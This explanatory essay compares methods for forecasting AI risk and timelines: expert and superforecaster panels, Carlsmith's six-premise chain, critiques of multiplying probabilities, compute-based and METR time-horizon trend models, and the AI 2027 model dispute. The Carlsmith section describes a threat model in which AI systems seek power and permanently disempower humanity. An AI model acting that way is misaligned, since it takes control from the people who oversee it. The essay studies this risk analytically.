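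The experts and superforecasters gave different extinction forecasts mainly because they disagreed about how likely powerful AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions of people. They gave powerful AI about the same chance of arriving by 2100. They also roughly agreed on the chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone. Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, though dividing medians only approximates this chance.

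The result is discouraging for methods that rely on exchanging reasons between rounds. Participants can disagree at the start of a tournament because they misread definitions or don't know some of the facts, but four months of discussion should have removed most of these causes. The institute ran a follow-up study to find out what participants still disagreed about.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

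The same institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. One early survey included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Participants explain their forecasts in writing, and the institute publishes the questions, the results for each group and an analysis of the explanations.

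The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can distinguish a change of mind from a change in who replied, which the AI Impacts surveys can't easily do. It asked LEAP participants in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where level 7 is comparable to credit cards and level 8 to electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of the participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

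In the spring survey, the institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

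The LEAP experts' 50% date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, which they consider 80% likely, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. On the same arithmetic, it reaches 60% by 2065, which puts the even-odds date somewhere in the late 2050s. This widens the gap with the survey of AI researchers, who gave 2042 for machines that do every task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. That is in most respects harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI, so a planner who took one figure from each study would conclude that AI will master all work, including physical work, well before it masters office work. Different samples, different years and LEAP's requirement that the system be on sale may account for some of the difference.

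LEAP's survey on catastrophe followed a few weeks later. Its results, given earlier, were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the 2030 figure depends heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert gave 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The typical expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, compared with about 30% if it is slow.

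In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before that point.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. The team invited some experts directly, recruited others through colleagues' nominations, and let others volunteer if they had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications.

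The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 categories. For each category, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". After each round, they received charts of the group's answers and the anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. The team set a threshold for consensus on questions such as who is responsible for a risk, but not on the probabilities of harm. At the end, experts still differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe.

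The highest figures for catastrophic harm by 2030, assuming no further efforts to reduce the risk, were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The figure for false information, which ranked fifth in overall severity, was 12.8%, with a margin of error from 8.9% to 18.1%. The researchers acknowledge that small changes in the definitions could therefore move some of the 18 categories below 10%, the threshold they chose as a convenient point of comparison.

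### Why one panel gives 0.3% and the other more than 10%

LEAP's 0.3% covers catastrophe from AI as a whole, yet the Delphi experts gave more than 10% to 18 separate categories. Their figure for dangerous capabilities alone is about 70 times LEAP's total. The studies differ in almost every part of the question:

| | LEAP | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, about 800 million people | More than 1 million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to, for example, democracy or privacy |
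| Scope | All AI-caused catastrophes | Each of 24 categories separately |
| Assumption | None about policy | No additional measures against AI risk |
| Published figure | Median | Mean |
| Respondents | The expert panel | People with expertise in the category |

The definition looks like the most important difference, since the Delphi threshold for deaths is 800 times lower and financial damage alone can qualify. LEAP's forecasts for a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, can be used to estimate how much the definition matters. LEAP's experts give such a disaster a 62% chance by 2050, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports a one-in-four chance that, if it happens, it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 15% by 2031, about fifty times the 0.3% from the same experts for the larger event.

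This smaller disaster has the same financial threshold as the Delphi study and a much lower one for deaths. Intangible harms aside, LEAP's experts would presumably give a single event that meets the Delphi definition a probability between 0.3% and 15%, depending on whether they had $100 billion of damage or 50 deaths in mind. If their probability is close to 15%, the definition explains nearly all of the gap. If it is 3%, the definition explains a factor of ten and leaves a factor of seven unexplained.

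Some of the rest may come from how the experts counted losses. LEAP asked about an event, whereas the Delphi experts judged the severity of harm over five years, and some may have added up many smaller losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, a rate that would total about $100 billion over five years without any single disaster. AI is responsible for only part of this, but an expert who counted this way could reasonably give a high probability. The Delphi team had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some risks already cost more than that each year.

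The estimates also depend on the policy assumed. When experts assumed cost-effective mitigation, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, a factor of about 1.8. Reporting means instead of medians probably raises the Delphi figures as well. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the mean was also about 1.8 times the median. If the same ratio held here, the two adjustments would together account for a factor of about three. The Delphi data are public, so anyone can calculate the medians and replace this guess with the actual ratio.

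The choice of experts probably explains some of the remaining difference. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists may be most worried about their own area. Readers can't measure this effect from the two studies. Still, the two panels probably disagree far less than 0.3% and 21.5% suggest, and a newspaper that quoted both as the chance of an "AI catastrophe by 2030" would mislead its readers.

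### From reasons to a number

This comparison was possible because both teams published their definitions. The published wording also let a reader catch the error over progress scenarios in *Introducing LEAP*, where the 23% given for rapid progress was a predicted share of panellists, not the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of colleagues to choose rapid progress.

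Panels show what people think much better than they show the reasons for a given estimate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk may be nothing more than guesses. They say that policymakers who act on a probability must be able to explain it to the public. They object to estimates of existential risk, which do not come from any validated model, but not to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable. Polling more people doesn't answer their objection, because the median of 200 guesses is still a guess, even if it is less affected by extreme answers.

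Written explanations help, but a summary of them seldom explains the published number. The median is the forecast of whoever is in the middle, whose reasons may differ from those most panellists gave. Two people can also give the same reason and very different probabilities. LEAP's optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt, but a reader can't work out from that argument whether the risk by 2050 should be 1% or 10%.

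A panellist might put the risk at 1% because she expects a smaller disaster to bring in strict rules first. She might think the risk would be 10% without such rules, and that there is a 90% chance they arrive in time and work, which leaves a tenth of the original risk. A reader who puts that chance at 50% would get 5% instead. But the reader needs the 10% and the 90% to work this out, and the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives this argument without such numbers.

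## Estimates built from a chain of premises

The panellist who expects strict rules to arrive in time has broken her forecast into steps. Decomposition does this for a whole catastrophe. The forecaster describes it as a series of events that all have to happen, estimates the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

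The formula is always true, so any mistakes come from the choice of steps or the probabilities people assign to them. If the catastrophe can also happen without some of the steps, the product is only a lower bound on the overall risk.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The main example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. He estimates the chance that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070 and that this will be an existential catastrophe. By this he means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation, so people could survive one. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

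| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research and strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use such systems. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
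| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each number. He doubts premise 2, for example, because collections of specialised systems might do most useful work without any of them planning like an agent. He doubts premise 4 partly because he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings. Premise 1 rests on a forecast of AI progress that he doesn't argue for in the report, and he invites readers to substitute their own.

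He calls the result "highly-unstable". Using low and high values for the premises, he got products from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to above 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so although readers can recompute the original 5%, they can't tell which premises account for the increase.

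Separate premises also let other researchers look for evidence on one point at a time. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) organises its material under claims that closely follow Carlsmith's and includes a table matching its claims to his.

### Twelve reviewers and a group of superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report, and Carlsmith published the comments of twelve of them, with their probabilities. Ten gave numbers that fit his premises:

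| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
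| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |

Nate Soares merged several premises and estimated more than 77%. An anonymous computer scientist estimated less than 0.001%. The highest and lowest of the twelve overall estimates differ by a factor of almost four million, but the median is about 3%, close to Carlsmith's own 5%.

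The table shows which premises account for the reviewers' different totals. Aschenbrenner's total is a tenth of Carlsmith's, yet the two agree exactly on premises 2, 3 and 4. They differ only on when powerful AI will arrive, whether people can correct the problem once it starts, and how bad a world run by AI would be. Thorstad's total depends on his very low probabilities for premises 3 and 5. If he accepted Carlsmith's 40% for both and kept his other answers, his total would rise to 0.7%, about 32,000 times as high. Debating when AI will arrive would therefore do little to narrow the gap between Thorstad and Carlsmith.

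Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters about the same premises, with funding from Open Philanthropy. The superforecasters first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and last updated their forecasts in May 2023. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith reports their median probabilities for the six premises as 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. Their median probability that all six were true was 1%.

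The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, for which their medians multiply to 42% and his estimates to 21%. They were much less worried about the last three, for which the products are 0.5% and 25%. Most of that second difference comes from premise 5, to which they gave 5% and he gave 40%. Like the participants in the 2022 tournament, they disagreed with the more worried side mainly about what happens after powerful AI arrives.

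Their answers elsewhere in the project are a reason for some caution about the wording. They gave only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, half their figure for the systems in premise 1. Carlsmith notes that both answers can be right because the definitions differ, but he wonders whether the difference justifies so large a gap. They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070, so the 2070 deadline may explain part of their low total.

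Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat but did not move far towards their estimate. He had not found their written arguments very persuasive, was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions, and had already taken into account that other thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also thinks premise 6 is largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill gives no special authority. This is fair, but replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise their product only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

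He had also come to think that superforecasters tend to give lower estimates even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. A participant in the 2022 tournament replied that most superforecasters there had not engaged that deeply, and that the participant's own subgroup had barely argued. If other subgroups were similar, the tournament is weaker evidence that discussion fails to change minds.

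### Whether a long chain makes the risk look too small

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, argues that a chain with enough steps can make almost anything look improbable, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His best-known example, which Tim van Gelder (2016) describes in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, is Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which he went on to win. Silver got this figure by listing six stages that Trump had to pass and giving him a 50% chance at each.

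Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis that forecasters give too little weight to what passing the earlier stages would show, overlook other routes to the same result, and avoid extreme probabilities.

Winning earlier stages can make winning later ones much more likely. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of winning each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. Considered alone, each stage has a 50% chance, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But the stages are not independent, because the candidate's strength affects all of them. A candidate who has won five stages is almost certainly strong, so the chance of winning the sixth is about 90%, and the chance of winning all six is 27%.

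Carlsmith states each premise as conditional on the earlier ones, so he doesn't make the simple version of this mistake. He may still have adjusted too little. His optimism about premises 4 and 5 depends on people responding well to early failures. If AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, people have probably responded badly to the warnings, and may well go on doing so. Kokotajlo, who thinks much of the optimism about AI depends on such warnings, gave premises 4 and 5 probabilities of 90% and 95%. Putting his two figures into Carlsmith's chain raises the result from 5% to 17%. Carlsmith allowed for this to some extent, since he says things would look "dire" by that stage, but nobody can tell from his 40% for premise 5 how large the allowance was.

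Avoiding extreme probabilities also has a large effect. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80% can't get more than 26% from six premises, however strong the evidence. Carlsmith tried to check for this by rewriting his argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is 4.6%, almost the same as before. By his own account this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. A better check would be to give the long and short versions to different people.

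The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but they gave 1% for all six together. The fallacy would produce this gap, though it could also arise without any bias, since a group's medians for the premises needn't multiply to its median for all six. Good Judgment also asked each forecaster whether the product of their own estimates differed from their direct estimate, which is a more useful comparison because it concerns one person's beliefs.

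Carlsmith acknowledges that the objection about other routes applies to his argument. A company could release a dangerous system by accident, or researchers could build one out of curiosity, without strong incentives to do so. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Some reviewers would add more. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall figure is 65%. Lifland gave 30% for Carlsmith's scenario and 35–40% for existential catastrophe from AI by any route.

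In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares calls 5% much too low, and he thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. If it needed three things, each with an 80% chance given the others, the probability of surviving would be 51% and the risk 49%. This approach is no more neutral than Carlsmith's. Someone who avoids extreme probabilities will find either survival or catastrophe unlikely if it has many requirements. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the corresponding error with lists of alternatives: ten independent routes to disaster at 10% each give a 65% chance of at least one. A forecaster could estimate the risk both ways and treat any difference as a sign that some of the probabilities are wrong.

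Kaufman defends multiplying probabilities. When Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of whether cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work, Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he saw only one realistic route to success. He admitted that an early version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. Businesses use the same method to estimate how many potential customers will complete a purchase, and he says it works much better than guessing the total. But a business can count how many people drop out at each step, whereas Carlsmith had to guess every number.

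These criticisms are good reasons to check a chain of premises, but a single overall estimate has the same problems, and they are harder to see. Carlsmith points out that when an argument has few premises, readers can miss how many things have to happen for its conclusion to be true.

### Combining several people's chains

Suppose one expert gives 90% to each of three steps and another gives 10% to each. Their own totals are 72.9% and 0.1%. An analyst can combine them in several ways:

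| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the two answers at each step, then multiply the averages | 12.5% |
| Multiply each expert's answers, then average the products | 36.5% |
| Multiply each expert's answers, then take the geometric mean of the products | 2.7% |

The highest result is more than thirteen times the lowest, even though the experts' estimates are the same in each case. The 36.5% figure rests on the assumption that each expert is either right about every step or wrong about every step. The 12.5% figure includes combinations of views that neither expert holds, such as 90% for the first step and 10% for the next. It makes sense only if being right about one step is no evidence of being right about the others. The 2.7% figure makes sense only if the second expert's 0.1% is based on knowledge.

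A very low probability doesn't always reflect knowledge. In the data that Good Judgment first sent to Carlsmith, one superforecaster appeared to have answered 0.01% to several questions. The superforecaster had actually written responses such as "No answer" and "Less than .5%" in the review, and Carlsmith corrected the entries.

### Froolow's distributions

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay posted under the name Froolow, Alex Bates argues that forecasters should look at the whole range of results instead of a single figure. He wrote it for a contest run by the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if advanced AI arrives.

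Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least partly expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's but assumed that general AI would be invented, removed the 2070 deadline, and added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately order an AI to do something catastrophic. When he combined the answers to each question and multiplied the results, he got 18.7%. Asked directly for the overall probability, respondents gave a similar figure, 23.2%.

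He then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the number of alien civilisations:

1. For each step, pick one respondent's answer at random.
2. Multiply the chosen answers to get one artificial forecast.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and look at how the forecasts are spread.

About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, and 7.6% were above 35%. The geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. The forecasts are mostly low because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied, so one low probability makes the result low and no other step can raise it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves this unchanged.

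Bates concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and that funders should try to find out whether it is. In the comments on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, he compares this to buying a house with a 10% chance of fire each year. If the buyer learns that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician wired the house and 1% otherwise, it makes sense to find out who wired it before buying expensive insurance.

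Several commenters accepted this but rejected 1.6% as the overall probability. If the artificial forecasts describe the worlds we might be in, the chance of catastrophe is their ordinary average, which is 9.65%. The worlds above 35% alone rule out 1.6%, since a 7.6% chance of a risk of at least 35% already contributes 2.7%. Bates replied that the geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to combine forecasts, but he cared more about the distribution than any summary of it.

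The distribution also shows how much the respondents disagreed, not how uncertain the outcome is. One person may answer 50% because she thinks the outcome depends on chance events still to come. Another may give the same answer because he thinks the problem is either very easy or almost impossible and doesn't know which. Finding out more now would help only the second person, but the survey records the same number for both.

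Picking each answer separately also treats the steps as unrelated, and a commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* objected that they are not. Respondents' own chains tended to give higher products than the artificial ones, which suggests that people who were optimistic about one step were often optimistic about others. Bates thought the correlation was too weak to change his conclusion. He reported that the 19 answers below 10% came from ten of the 42 respondents, three of whom gave three or more each. If those answers had been scattered at random, fewer than one person would be expected to give that many. Random picking therefore spreads a few people's doubts across more forecasts. Over a third of the artificial chains contain at least one answer below 10%, although only about a quarter of the respondents gave one.

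The correlation probably explains only part of the result. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers and took the geometric mean of odds, he got 2.3%, still far below 18.7%. Removing outliers, including the lowest tenth of the answers to each question, had a larger effect, raising the 1.6% to about 7%. Another commenter showed how much the structure contributes by multiplying six random numbers between 10% and 90%, which gives about 1.6% on average.

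### From a chain to a network

Bates agreed that a model should multiply probabilities where several things must all happen and add them where there are separate routes. The only published models he found that did this with numbers were Carlsmith's and the reviews of it. He hoped for something better from the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, which mapped the arguments about AI risk as a network, where one claim can affect several others and several routes can lead to the same catastrophe. For example, people's response to early failures could appear once, with links to both premise 4 and premise 5, instead of being an unstated part of two separate guesses. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* recommends MTAIR as a more thorough attempt to model the world than its own.

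Assigning probabilities is much harder in a network than in a chain. Carlsmith's chain needs six probabilities. In a network, a single claim that depends on five other true-or-false claims can need 32, one for every combination. Few experts would have thought carefully about most of these, and a reader who disagreed with the result would have far more inputs to search through.

Bates regarded his survey as a stopgap until MTAIR produced "definitive" numbers. The superforecasters who considered the question in 2023 still worked from Carlsmith's six premises.

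## Projections of AI capability from measured trends

Carlsmith's first premise depends on how fast AI improves, and trend models try to forecast this from data. The modeller picks a quantity that has grown steadily, decides what level of it would correspond to the AI systems in question, and calculates when the trend will get there:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

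If a quantity doubles every six months and has to grow a thousandfold to reach a threshold, it needs about ten doublings, or five years. Modellers can measure the current level and the past doubling time, but they have to judge where the threshold lies, because no AI system has reached it, and whether the doubling time will stay the same.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra published the most influential early forecasting model, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), while at Open Philanthropy. TAI, or transformative AI, means AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her model is based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, she treated compute as a key bottleneck. This let her replace the vague question of when transformative AI will arrive with the more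 concrete question of when developers will be able to afford enough compute.

Her method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative system. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up and the computation that evolution performed to produce the brain. She gave these "anchors" 90% of the weight between them and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are too low. The result is a range of possible requirements, each with a probability.
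2. Project how much compute a developer could afford in each future year, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets.
3. For each year, add up the probabilities of all the requirements that a developer could meet by then.

For instance, if requirements with a combined probability of 30% were affordable by 2040, the model would give a 30% chance of transformative AI by that year. Cotra's median date was about 2050.

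The amount of compute required is the least certain input. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, depending on what people measure. The effect on the forecast date depends on how fast compute grows. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and at fivefold growth an error of a factor of 100 moves the date by only three years. But part of that growth comes from rising budgets, which can't keep multiplying for decades. If growth slowed to a doubling every two years, the same error would move the date by 13 years. The model also assumes, without evidence, that a system trained with as much compute as a brain would be as capable as one.

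Cotra released the report as a work in progress so that others could criticise and build on it. One reviewer's main criticism, in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach, which gives some weight to each of several competing frameworks. Karnofsky accepts most of the objections he has heard but still finds the method useful. He argues in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that its purpose is to set rough limits on the date.

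In August 2022 Cotra published an update that moved her own median forecast up to about 2040. Algorithms and training compute had improved faster than her original report assumed, and because the report's inputs were public, readers could see which ones had underestimated progress. Sarma and colleagues cite later analyses that put newer trend data into such models and get dates around 2030.

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, added a feedback loop to Cotra's approach. He divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more compute it would take to get from AI that can do 20% of them to AI that can do them all. In the model, research speeds up and software becomes more efficient as AI takes over tasks. The same hardware can then train a more capable system, which takes over more tasks. Under many sets of assumptions, the step from AI that helps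 researchers slightly to AI that replaces them takes a few years instead of decades. The model originally projected human-level AI in 2040. The AI Futures Project reports in *AI Futures Model* (2025) that newer data on compute and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Sarma and colleagues found that nobody had systematically replicated or stress-tested either Cotra's model or Davidson's, even though both were open to inspection.

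### Time horizons

Compute is an input to AI progress, and a forecaster who starts from it has to guess what it will buy. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures what the systems can do. It expresses the result as a time horizon, the length of task that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR arrives at the trend in four steps:

1. Skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
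2. An AI system attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the system's successes and failures. If a task takes people t hours, the chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks.
4. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits a line to the logarithms, which gives a doubling time.

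With b = 1, a system with a 12-hour horizon succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks, 80% of the time on three-hour tasks and 20% on 48-hour tasks. The hours are how long the tasks take people, and the system may finish in minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, one of about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours. METR's May 2026 update to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a system succeeds at nearly every task in the test, the results give little information about the task length at which its success would fall to 50%.

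The doubling time of METR's time horizon depends on which years the modeller includes. From 2019 to 2025 it was about seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* put it at 89 days since 2024, although METR's March 2026 correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a little over four months for METR's 80% horizon.

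These differences affect even short projections. A working month is about 167 hours, so a system with a 12-hour horizon is 3.8 doublings away from month-long tasks. Reaching a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would take about two more doublings if the 50% horizon remains roughly four times the 80% horizon, as it was in mid-2025. The projections in the table start from February 2026.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
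|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months (January 2027) | 17 months (July 2027) |
| 4 months | 15 months (May 2027) | 23 months (January 2028) |
| 7 months | 27 months (May 2028) | 41 months (July 2029) |

All six dates are extrapolations beyond what the test can measure, since 167 hours is more than ten times METR's limit. Unless METR adds much longer tasks, its test won't be able to confirm that a system has reached the threshold. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and was one of Carlsmith's reviewers, worries that METR will have largely given up measuring horizons by 2027, because building tasks and paying people to attempt them costs more as the tasks get longer.

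*AI Futures Model* lists other problems with the trend. The people who attempted the longer tasks seem to have been more skilled than those who attempted the shorter ones, so an hour does not mean the same thing throughout the scale. The way the curve is fitted also means that a system can improve on some group of tasks and end up with a shorter horizon. *AI Futures Model* still rates the trend as the best single source of evidence. But METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic checks, and much research work has neither, so a month-long horizon on the test may not mean that AI can do a month of a researcher's job.

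### The AI 2027 model and its critic

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI could become superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. The scenario came with several research supplements, including a timelines model by Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers. The model estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The authors published the model's code, about 300 lines, and offered to pay people who found mistakes.

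The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's trend for the 80% horizon, starting at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic set the threshold for a superhuman coder at tasks that take a person 1.5 months, while Lifland set it at tasks that take ten years. The forecasters divided most of their probability between an exponential curve, in which the doubling time stays constant, and a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

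Two months later a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the equations and the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The write-up contained almost no equations, so titotal derived one for the superexponential curve. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

As n grows, this approaches 45 months and never exceeds it. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value, and passes any finite threshold before then. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026.

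The superexponential curve also makes the forecasters' disagreement about the threshold look unimportant. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, Jurkovic's threshold is about 45 months away and Lifland's about 73. On the superexponential curve they are about 29 and 37 months away, so the gap shrinks from 28 months to eight. These figures exclude the model's adjustment for AI speeding up AI research. The choice of curve greatly affects the result, yet the authors gave little argument for this one and treated the 10% reduction in each successive doubling time as certain.

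Other problems were matters of fact that anyone with the code could check:

- The adjustment for AI speeding up research implied that progress was already 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect was 3% to 30%.
- The more complex method, which the authors preferred, was supposed to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. The code contained no such curve. The forecasters had entered their own dates for when AI would reach the top human score.
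- A graph that the authors shared as an illustration of their forecast did not come from the model. Its caption said that each doubling gets 15% easier, where the model used 10%.

titotal had to make a correction too. The critique first called the omission of the RE-Bench dates from the write-up a falsehood, but the dates were in a table that titotal had missed. titotal apologised, while maintaining that the write-up gave readers the wrong impression.

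The forecasters accepted several of these points at once and paid titotal $500. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, acknowledges "a few outright errors". Fixing the bug in the adjustment for faster research moved the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. The forecasters also made other changes prompted by titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of their own. Together, all the changes moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

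Publishing the model therefore let outsiders find large errors, but it took a skilled critic a great deal of spare time, and the critique was almost as long as the write-up it examined. The scenario's authors say hundreds of people reviewed it before publication, though some saw only parts of it. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another outsider who had run the code reports setting the chance of superexponential growth to almost zero because it looked suspicious, but missing much of what titotal found. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, remarks that the way to attract a critique as thorough as titotal's is to post a wrong answer at length. Public code makes checking possible, but few people will do it unless the forecast is famous or someone pays them.

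The exchange did less to settle disagreements of judgement. titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data about equally well. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of a few months at that point. Six curves that a forecaster could defend gave dates for a superhuman coder ranging from less than a year away to never. titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on such models. Lifland and his colleagues replied that everyone who chooses a career relies on some forecast of AI, if only implicitly, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

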